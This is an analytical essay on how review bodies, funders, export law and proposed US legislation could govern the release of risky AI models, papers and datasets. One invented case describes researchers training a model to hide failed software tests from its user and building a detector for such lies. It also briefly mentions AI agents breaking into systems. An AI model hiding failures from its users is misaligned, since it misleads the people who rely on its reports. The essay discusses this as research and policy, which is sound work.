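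Developers of biological AI often make their main decision about what to withhold before training. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, is a model that analyzes and generates genetic sequences. Citing the risk of misuse, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. They then published the weights, code and training data. As intended, the model did poorly on those viruses. Later that year, James Black and colleagues showed that further training could restore part of the missing ability. The filter is therefore a useful obstacle to people without much skill or data, but a weaker one to specialists.

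Evo 2's developers consulted experts on safety, but no outside body had to approve the release, which was normal for the field. The US dual-use rules of the time covered experiments on listed organisms. They encouraged researchers to watch for risks in computer models but did not require a review of those models. Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS remains unusual because a separate committee judges who may have the withheld material, though the researchers themselves decided what to withhold.

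## What review bodies have been proposed for AI, and how would they work?

Company staff and individual authors still decide for themselves whether to release most AI artifacts. Since 2019, several researchers have designed bodies that would advise them or, in a few versions, overrule them. The designs differ most in what triggers a review, and a body would never see a release that didn't trigger one, however dangerous. One body would examine projects before they begin, another only papers that a referee flags, and another only artifacts that their makers already want to withhold.

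### A committee at every institution

Universities already run separate committees to review research involving people, animals and recombinant DNA. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, compared all three and chose the DNA committees, known as biosafety committees, as the best model for AI. These committees deal with science whose risks are still uncertain and sort projects by how dangerous they are.

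Each institution would set up a committee of at least seven people with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one from outside the institution. Jordan specifies seven "human members" because another member would represent AI systems as they became more capable, much as vets represent laboratory animals.

Before starting work, a researcher would fill in a form describing the system, the people who will interact with it, its network connections and security, the expected risks and benefits, any conflicts of interest, possible dual uses, and plans for sharing the results. The committee would then place the project in one of four risk groups. Group 1 projects pose no threat to people's welfare or their ability to make decisions. Jordan gives the example of a game that adjusts to the player. Group 2 includes autocorrect, and diagnostic software that might erode a doctor's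 skill. Group 4 covers irreparable harm with no foreseeable countermeasure, such as a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond anyone's control. Researchers would only have to notify the committee of a group 1 project, but they would need its approval for group 2. The most serious cases would also go to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorize. A public registry would list projects, much as existing registries list clinical trials.

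These groups don't match current concerns about AI well. They rank systems mainly by how much each one weakens human judgement, so they include autocorrect but have no obvious place for a model that finds flaws in software. Jordan would prefer the federal committee to review weapons and other dual-use research, which would cover some of what the groups leave out.

Jordan also writes that such committees fail when officials stack the membership, powerful interests capture the committee, researchers who cannot appeal start to evade the rules, or the agency in charge is too weak to enforce them. Yet Jordan's own design includes no appeals process. Its great advantage is that it would catch a project whose makers see nothing wrong with it, but it would require a large bureaucracy. The United States had 1,362 registered biosafety committees in September 2019, and far more university groups use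 AI today than altered DNA then.

### Flagged papers and requests for access

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, recommended that journals and conferences set up a second review, separate from peer review, for papers that pose a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept. Ordinary referees can judge whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences of their work, but judging the danger itself takes other kinds of expertise, so the second review would go to a panel from several fields. The panel would look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by redacting it, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to people it had vetted.

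The partnership added a rule that the panel should not rely only on the risks the authors list. If it did, an author who listed risks honestly would be more likely to have a paper blocked than one who left them out. The partnership also suggested that bigger advances need a fuller discussion of risk, which creates a similar problem because it gives authors a reason to describe their work as minor.

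The partnership also encouraged the field to consider an equivalent of NSABB, preferably before a disaster like the anthrax letters forced it to act. It saw two problems with copying that board. NSABB belongs to one country, and its reversal over H5N1 left people unsure whether anyone would have followed its first recommendation. It left others to decide the new body's membership, records and appeals.

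In May 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a review board for *foundation models*, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. At the time, some developers published their largest models, some sold access to them and others released only a paper. The paper argued that developers should not each set their release policy alone, because one developer could cause great harm by releasing something unsafe.

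A developer would first announce which models outside researchers could apply to study. A researcher would then send a proposal of two or three pages stating the goal, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, importance and ethics statement. They could question the researcher and negotiate a different kind of access. The board's chairs would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision, and the public would know if it went against the recommendation.

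Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from many such decisions, as common law does from judges' rulings. This seems more realistic than asking a divided field to agree on rules in advance. But the board would handle only research access, and only for developers who invited applications. It could not limit access to a model whose weights were already public, so it would do more to widen access to closed models than to restrict open ones.

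### A board for one company

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the options for a company that wants its own board. The board might write the company's policy on dangerous findings, review particular models and papers before release, or commission an outside review.

The main choice is whether to put the board inside the company or outside it. Employees on an internal board can get information easily, but managers can dissolve the board, and members who oppose a profitable launch have little protection. An external board is a separate legal body whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. The company could still release a product against the board's decision, but it would be in breach of contract. For a product worth billions, the penalty would have to be enormous to deter it. As a compromise, the contract might let the company's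 directors overrule the board, but only by the same majority as the board's own vote.

Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. It had 22 members and could reverse Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a trust and appoints the trustees, who appoint the members. The board is an encouraging precedent, but a wrong decision about a post does Meta very little harm, and a company would give up much more by letting outsiders hold back its best model.

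Other boards have collapsed. Google shut down an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned because the company had announced, without consulting them, plans to put Taser-carrying drones in schools. Members can embarrass a company by resigning publicly, but they can do so only once. The Axon board's main weakness was that the company chose what to show it.

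Axon's board also had only two official meetings a year, too few for a company that releases a new model every few months. Schuett and colleagues suggest that one external board could serve several companies. It would review more cases, cost each company less and be harder for any one of them to close.

### A committee for information hazards

The most detailed procedure appeared in July 2026. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes a code of conduct for AI safety research. The code expects researchers to publish their evidence, but it provides a ladder of four disclosure levels:

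- **L0, public:** the code, data, evaluation methods and overall results.
- **L1, public with redactions:** the same material without the most dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks.
- **L2, controlled access:** sensitive artifacts for vetted people who agree to conditions, such as researchers who want to repeat the work.
- **L3, delayed release:** an announcement now that the artifacts exist and why the team is holding them back, with release once the risk has fallen.

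Permanent secrecy is not on the ladder, although a committee could presumably keep renewing a restriction.

Navaie worried that researchers would use the word "infohazard" as an excuse to hide whatever they liked. Under Navaie's proposal, a team that wants to restrict an artifact would therefore have to convene a committee of at least three people: the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary.

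The requirements become stricter as more depends on the research. If a paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, even a company must include a named external reviewer. If people will use the claim to justify deploying a system or making policy, the decision needs a formal body with standing members and minutes, and its chair must attest that the members applied the criteria in good faith.

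For each restriction, the committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the artifact, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible that is, and how much harm to expect
3. whether redaction, publishing only combined figures, or controlled access would reduce the risk
4. which disclosure level applies
5. the date or condition for reconsidering

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The team then publishes a log entry that gives the disclosure level, the kinds of artifact withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the people who signed. The log does not include the dangerous material. Navaie expects people to reason more carefully when they are named, and critics will know whom to challenge.

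Other researchers can appeal a restriction through a public channel for corrections. They may argue that it is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the team has kept it past its date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

This would have helped in the botulinum case, where the discoverer alone decided which of his peers could check his work. But the principal investigator still sits on the committee, and Navaie does not say how the members should vote. Suppose a team wants to withhold data it should publish, perhaps to stay ahead of rivals. If each of the two outsiders wrongly agrees 16% of the time and a majority is enough, the restriction passes about 29% of the time (1 − 0.84²), because the investigator needs only one ally. Three outsiders voting without the investigator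 would pass it about 7% of the time.

If all three members must agree, the bad restriction passes less than 3% of the time. But then either outsider can block a restriction that is needed, and at least one would do so 29% of the time. A simpler remedy is to let the investigator explain the work and answer questions but not vote.

A bigger problem is that only a decision to withhold triggers Navaie's procedure. A team that wants to publish everything, as the H5N1 researchers did, never has to convene the committee. The procedure therefore protects the public against needless secrecy but does almost nothing to prevent reckless release. The same five-part form would work for both if the code also required it before the release of certain artifacts.

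Nobody has yet tried the committee. Navaie tested a different part of the code, a scoring system for papers, on eight well-known studies. A second person scored three of them and mostly agreed. In a separate pilot, none of ten safety papers cited an independent check of its main claim, which suggests that outside scrutiny of any kind is uncommon in this field.

| Proposal | What starts a review | Who reviews | Who decides | Public record | Appeal |
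|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | A researcher plans a project | At least seven people, one or more from outside the institution | The committee, with a federal committee for the riskiest work | A registry of projects | Needed, but no procedure given |
| Partnership on AI | Someone flags a paper | Experts from several fields | The journal or conference | Not specified | Not specified |
| Liang and colleagues | A researcher asks to study a model | At least three board members, one from the developer | The developer | Open by default, including any departure from the advice | None, though the researcher can answer questions |
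| Schuett and colleagues | The company chooses, for example before a release | Usually 10 to 20 people | The company or the board, depending on the contract | The company chooses | The directors might be able to overrule the board |
| Navaie | A team wants to withhold something | At least three people, one of them the principal investigator | The committee | A log entry with the signers' names | A fresh committee, at least half of it new |

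### An invented case

Suppose a university team writes 6,000 sample conversations in which an AI agent hides failed software tests from its user, then trains a small open-weight model on them to make it deceptive. The model starts to hide other failures too. The team builds a detector that catches most of these lies. It wants to publish its paper and the detector, but the lead researcher is nervous about releasing the conversations and the trained model.

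The paper claims that the detector reduces the risk of deceptive failures, so Navaie's stricter requirements apply. The lead researcher recruits a safety researcher from another university and a software security specialist.

They first ask who might misuse the data. A criminal could train a stronger coding agent on the conversations and persuade a company to install it. An AI developer might also collect the conversations from the internet by accident, which could teach its next model to lie. The security specialist considers the first danger real but modest, since anyone able to carry out the plan could write similar conversations within a week. Nobody on the committee can confidently estimate the second danger.

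The third part of the form covers ways to reduce the risk. Password-protecting the file would keep out most automated data collection. The team could also run other groups' detectors on its model, so those groups could test them without getting a copy of the model. The safety researcher wants to release the conversations publicly in a password-protected file, because other groups will need to read them to find out why the deception spread. The lead researcher prefers controlled access, and the security specialist agrees to that for a year.

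The committee therefore makes the paper, the detector and the test results public at L0 and puts the conversations and the model at L2. It will reconsider in 12 months, or earlier if another group publishes similar data. The log entry records the decision in a few lines, with three signatures.

Four months later, the team refuses a doctoral student at a small university access. The student appeals, pointing out that another group has just published similar conversations. At least two of the three members of the appeal committee must be new, but the lead researcher can serve again. The two newcomers see little point in guarding data that resembles what is already public. They release the conversations behind a password and leave the model on the team's own computers.

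The outcome seems sensible, and the student got a hearing from someone other than the person who had refused. But this happened only because the lead researcher was nervous. A more confident one could have uploaded everything on the first day without consulting anyone.

The other proposed bodies would have reviewed the case at different stages, if at all. Jordan's committee would have seen the plan before the conversations existed, when the team could still have chosen a weaker model or a narrower kind of lie. The Partnership on AI's panel would have met only if someone had flagged the paper, possibly after the files were online. Liang and colleagues' board, if the team had joined it, would have considered the student's request but left the final decision to the team. A company board would have had no role, because no company was involved.

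### The Stanford trial

Stanford University has tested a related body. Under US federal rules, the ethics committees that protect human subjects should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" from the research. Many therefore decline to review AI projects that do not experiment on people. Stanford created an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

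The panel worked with a university programme that funds AI research. Each applicant added a short statement about the project's main risks to society and how the team would address them. After the programme had picked the proposals it liked, the panel read them along with their statements. Its members came from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history. They could raise new risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes, and the programme released no money until the review was complete. The panel could recommend against funding a project, but the programme made the final decision.

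The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the year. It went back to the applicants at least once on all the large grants and on 29% of the small "seed" grants. The four issues it raised most often were dual use, harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, and whether the data represented everyone. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. All of them were willing to submit future projects, and some wanted more guidance on how to think about the risks.

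These are good results for a process that delayed researchers' funding, but they are self-reported and there was no comparison group. The changes to research plans also may not have prevented harm. Still, all the researchers were willing to go through the process again, which is strong evidence that researchers do not always resent such review.

Written statements seem to achieve less without a panel to review them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders mostly ask about public benefit on their forms, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. When a British funder had nanoscience researchers list risks with their applications, most focused on fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Stanford's panel could add risks that applicants had missed or left out.

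The trial did not cover publication. A panel that reads a proposal cannot know whether the finished model will be dangerous, and it never sees the dataset. The trial also relied on academics' need for grants, so it had no power over companies. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company might make its own scarce resources depend on a review, for instance by requiring one before a project can hire staff. Requiring a review before a project gets computing time might work even better, since every large model needs computing time.

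### The biosecurity board's AI assignment

The US government has already asked one official body, NSABB, to advise on the release of dangerous biological AI models and datasets. The November 2024 assignment, which NIH still posts in full, covers much of what a review body for AI would need to know. NSABB was to suggest clear criteria for weighing risks and benefits, tests of whether a model can help with dangerous tasks, checks on a model's users, and ways to decide on publication, model release and controlled access.

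NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) lists the group's 12 members, mostly academics in biology, computer science, public health and ethics. One led AI work at a foundation for vaccine development, and another ran a biotechnology organization. None worked for a company that develops leading AI models. This kept the developers' interests out of the group, but it also meant that no member had taken part in a decision to release such a model.

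The work has apparently stalled. By September 2026 the board had not met since the day it received the assignment, although its charter expects about three meetings a year. NIH's page lists no report from the working group. The full board must discuss the group's advice before it goes to officials, and only two of the group's 12 members are among the board's five voting members. Three members are enough for a quorum, so three people could settle the board's advice on AI models that might help design a pandemic virus.

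The assignment is also out of date, because the board is supposed to follow the goals and definitions of the 2024 policy on dual-use research, which the White House replaced in July 2026. The new policy does not mention NSABB.

The US Government's new policy does not restrict most computational work. A team can use federal money to build a model that designs new biological agents, and use it to produce designs, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this group as a new oversight body that will review how people develop and use the technology, but the policy sets no deadline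 for the group, names no members and gives it no power to stop anything.

Review that begins only when someone proposes a laboratory experiment will not cover the release of an AI model. The policy also governs only work connected to federal funding, while anyone can download a published model. There is a reasonable argument for starting review at the laboratory stage, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined an open letter calling for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would add a check at the same stage. But Microsoft's researchers had already found that toxins redesigned with AI might evade such screening.

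### What carries over from biology?

Biology's boards handle very few cases. NSABB had reviewed six papers by the time of the H5N1 dispute, and NIH sent four projects for department-level review in over seven years. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. If referees had flagged papers as rarely as at *PLOS ONE*, about one in 5,000, a review panel would have had about four to consider. If they had flagged 1%, as an AI filter did with biology preprints, the panel would have had over 200. With three reviewers per paper, that would have required more than 600 reports in a few weeks. The Partnership on AI warned in 2021 that the field's peer reviewers were already overstretched. It suggested a shared database of experts, some of whom would need to be paid because no employer gives them time to review.

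Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a board that reviewed only those models might have a few dozen cases a year. Papers and datasets from thousands of small teams are harder to cover. A board could reserve full review for the few that score badly on a short form, accepting that it would miss some that needed review.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. NSABB took several months to review two papers, and the new national board for biology aims to finish a review in 90 days. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after it began offering the model to customers. A 90-day review of each AI model could take up a large part of its useful life, and competitors would gain from every week of delay. Developers would probably resist it more strongly than the virologists did.

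But a developer knows a model is coming long before the public does. Reviewers could agree on the tests during training and receive early versions, leaving little to do at the end. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and published their results within those 11 days. A board that meets twice a year couldn't work that quickly, so a review board would need full-time staff or members who can meet at short notice. Schuett and colleagues also caution that a high quorum can leave a board unable to act.

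Nobody can recall published copies of a virology paper or an AI model, but a model can be used as soon as it is downloaded, so review before release matters even more in AI. A disputed model or dataset should stay restricted until the appeal is over, because the team can still release it after winning and publication cannot be undone. The board would need a short deadline for deciding so that the restriction does not become an indefinite ban.

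AI reviewers have an easier task than NSABB had in one respect, because systems for sharing sensitive details with selected researchers are already routine for AI models. Redaction of the H5N1 papers failed because no one could build such a system in time. Liang and colleagues describe several for AI models, from running an outsider's test on the developer's behalf to letting researchers work with the weights on the developer's own computers. An AI board that finds full publication too dangerous can therefore choose limited access instead of complete secrecy. Datasets are harder to share this way, since researchers usually need to read them, and reading is hard to distinguish from copying.

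AI also differs from virology in where the qualified reviewers work. The virologists who could assess the H5N1 papers had conflicts of interest, but they mostly worked at universities and public institutes and did not share an employer. Many of the people who best understand the strongest AI models work for the companies that build them, and the Partnership on AI notes that academics often hold a second post at a technology company. A review board without these experts may miss what a model can do, but outsiders will not trust a board that has too many of them.

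A reviewer has to judge how a model could be misused as well as what it can do. Specialists in disease, computer security and crime mostly work outside AI companies, and they can learn a lot from using a model even if they could not have built one. Companies' employees could give evidence to the board without voting, and former employees could join after a few years away. The board would also need a right to see the company's test results. Otherwise it would depend on whatever the company chose to show it, as Axon's board did.

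AI also has no agreed list of dangerous items. Biology long had one, which covered 15 named agents and seven kinds of experiment. For AI, Jordan's risk groups concentrate on harm to human judgement, while the Partnership on AI suggested extra scrutiny for work that makes some activity vastly easier to scale up, imitates human beings or threatens civil liberties. Two boards using these criteria could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, a model that finds software flaws would clearly qualify on the partnership's list but might not on Jordan's.

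The 2026 policy abandoned those lists, though, so biology's example is less enviable than it looks. AI reviewers can also test an artifact directly and safely before release, which biologists seldom can. A threshold such as "gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon" is vague, but evaluators can at least gather evidence about whether a model meets it. They cannot ethically test how well a new flu virus spreads among people.

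Another objection comes from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Many AI researchers have taken this as a reason to publish openly, but Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that the comparison may mislead. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can quickly write a fix and send it to every user. AI misuse may instead exploit people and institutions, which are harder to fix. If someone publishes a better way to generate convincing lies, nobody can quickly make the public harder to fool. The balance also depends on whether attackers would have found the method anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and how much effort defenders can put into a solution.

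Their argument applies more to some AI findings than to others. If a researcher finds a trick that gets around the safeguards on a hosted model, the company can block it within days, but it cannot block a trick that works on an open-weight model people have already downloaded. A deceptive model organism probably helps defenders more than attackers, since most criminals want a tool that obeys them. And defenders can repair the software flaws that a model such as Claude Mythos Preview finds.

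Where Shevlane and Dafoe are right, AI resembles biology more than computer security, because a vaccine also takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. That strengthens the case for borrowing from biology's review boards. It also suggests that any review form should cover how quickly defenders could respond and how many people would have to cooperate. NSABB's checklist for the flu papers covered whether adequate countermeasures existed, but Navaie's form covers only whether limiting the disclosure would reduce the risk.

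## What power could a review body have over companies and other countries?

A board's opinion of a dangerous model or paper matters only if someone acts on it. NSABB's advice took effect in 2011 because a government department endorsed it and two journals chose to wait. An AI company with a finished product may be less willing to wait, and a developer in another country can ignore the board. A review body could get power over them through their own promises, conditions on funding, export law, or a law that requires approval before release.

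### Promises

The best precedent for voluntary review comes from cryptography. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish encryption methods. Until then, most work in the field had been done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted to see the researchers' papers before publication. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send NSA their manuscripts. The agency could suggest changes or ask an author not to publish. Authors who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory committee, and they did not have to comply with any request. One member dissented, the computer scientist George Davida, whose patent application the government had briefly put under a secrecy order in 1978.

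Some researchers did send in papers, but little is publicly known about what NSA asked them to change. In the best-known case, in 1989, Xerox submitted a paper in which its employee Ralph Merkle described two new encryption methods, and NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor with business to lose, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year.

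After meeting President Trump in September 2026, the leading American AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies are now due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

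Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but nobody can sue a company for breaking a moral obligation. Two weeks before the agreement, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued in Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that only a law could impose them on every company. None of the six developers that signed the agreement is Chinese.

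### Money

A funder can be stricter, since it can refuse to pay. Under the 2026 biology policy, a researcher who commits a violation can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences grants. But the largest AI developers don't depend on research grants, so this threat would mainly affect universities. Government contracts might influence companies more, as they probably did with Xerox.

American courts may also limit what a funder can demand. Around 1990, NIH offered Stanford University a contract for research on an artificial heart device. The terms let officials stop the researchers from publishing preliminary findings. Stanford refused and lost the contract. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that the condition violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Other courts need not follow that decision, and a narrower condition covering only dangerous methods might survive. But an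 agency that demanded a veto over every manuscript from a risky project would probably be challenged in court.

The government has a stronger legal claim to review what people publish when it has shared secrets with them. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review. A board might therefore offer AI companies classified information about threats in exchange for a binding right to review related publications, though few academics would accept these terms.

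### Licences

The Dutch government could require an export licence for the H5N1 research, a power NSABB lacked. In spring 2012 it told Ron Fouchier that he needed one to send his revised paper to *Science*, because European rules control technology that could help someone make biological weapons. He applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. *Science* published the paper in June.

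His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and the paper went beyond what others had published. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because the government had already granted the licence, and didn't decide whether such a paper needs one.

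After three years of litigation, European scientists still didn't know whether they needed permission. The distinction between basic and practical research is also a poor guide to danger, because an experiment done purely out of curiosity can produce a dangerous virus.

The US government used export law against an AI company in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic disabled its new models (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced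 that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, ChinaTechNews, 2026, reposted from CNBC). Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The system's rules were still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models they covered or whether a company could share a model with a foreign government.

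This is the strongest power that anyone has yet exercised over an American AI release, and officials used it within days. But it is a bad example for a review body to follow. A company cannot show that officials misapplied a rule if it doesn't know the rule, and the public cannot tell a safety decision from a favour or a grudge. Export law can restrict a model that a company keeps on its own computers, but American export rules generally exempt material that is already public, which would include open weights.

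### Papers, code and weights

A US law requiring approval before release would have to survive the courts' hostility to *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before publication rather than a penalty afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how the doctrine might apply to two policies. One is *approval regulation*, under which a developer would need a licence to train a powerful model, publish its weights or sell access to it. The other is *research classification*, under which the government could declare AI findings secret, as it does with nuclear weapons research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, but the paper also presents arguments against its conclusions.

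Papers have the strongest protection. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read that decision as letting the government block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government has seldom met that standard. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, partly because the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the judge's reasoning.

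Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would face the same test, and that in 2025 the government lacked the hard evidence of destruction that it had for the bomb. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence that models can do harm, but they would not prove that a particular paper was about to cause a disaster. The same test would probably protect a virology paper from a compulsory version of NSABB unless the paper posed an immediate danger, which NSABB's majority did not find in Fouchier's.

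Legal protection for code is less certain. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that source code, which programmers write and read, was protected speech, and an appeal panel upheld the decision in 1999. But the appeal court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they heard it. Later courts have often upheld limits on what software does, even where they accepted that code can be expressive. Mark and Scher cite cases about nuclear reactor simulations, stock-trading programs and files for printing guns.

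*Weights* probably have the least protection. They are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, and no researcher reads them to learn another's ideas. Mark and Scher compare them to a skyscraper's lift shafts and foundations, which nobody regards as expression even though the whole building may be. Opponents could answer that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so the functional and expressive parts can't be separated. They could also cite listeners' rights. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda.

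If courts accept this distinction, a review body could veto a model's release but only advise on the paper describing it. A dataset of dangerous questions or deceptive conversations is harder to classify. People can read its text, so it seems closer to a paper, but a developer may use it only to train a model.

Even if model weights count as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive a legal challenge with the right safeguards. The law would have to set clear standards, require prompt decisions and let developers challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to justify it. The administration's unpublished framework fails to meet at least the requirement for clear standards.

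The government would find the safety tests harder to defend in court if a judge saw them as directed at what a model says. A rule about content must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling public interest, while a rule that ignores content needs only a substantial connection to an important one. A test of whether a model explains how to make a bioweapon looks like a rule about content. Critics could also argue that training a model to pass the test may change its other answers in ways nobody intended, which would amount to indirect censorship.

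Mark and Scher reply that preventing terrorism is a compelling interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either group involved was about to attack the United States. Their argument seems good for weapons but weaker for the danger that a model might escape human control, which a judge may find speculative. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that AI has strong protection.

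Mark and Scher also conclude that the power must come from Congress. They found no existing agency with general authority to restrict the release of advanced models, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. The current informal system might therefore lose in court if challenged, but a company that needs officials' approval for its next model has good reason not to sue.

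An agency with the authority could still be slow to use it. Before a major rule takes effect, the White House can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time spent writing the rule. Congress can waive some of them, and Mark and Scher think it should.

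### The bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who would decide on release | Standing in early December 2026 |
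|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, which would have to approve each covered model first | Schiff, a Democrat, announced its introduction in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The company, unless the model fails federal standards or the Commerce Secretary blocks it | A House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
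| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The company, unless the government blocks the model | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, leads it without a formal Republican partner |

The MONITOR Act differs mainly in that government inaction would block a release. A developer would need permission, so an overworked regulator would delay every release. This suits open weights, but it is burdensome for a hosted model that the company could switch off. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Putting that approach into law would itself be an improvement if the law included published standards and a right of appeal.

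The SAFE AI Act would give the government more information about the models it judges, because evaluators would test them before a company used them internally as well as before release. Under the Act, evaluators could have examined even the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others. The sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), adds civil penalties and a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

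The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, inspectors might not start work until mid-2028.

The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte first introduced would have required independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Without binding standards, the government could respond more freely to unforeseen dangers, but companies would find it harder to predict what might get a model blocked.

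Private verifiers could grow with the industry, but if companies choose and pay them, they will have a reason to please those companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that an approval requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. NSABB's stalled AI assignment shows that an official mandate can achieve little without them.

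Other proposals would intervene later or go further. In July Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order might work for a hosted model but would not stop downloaded copies. In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

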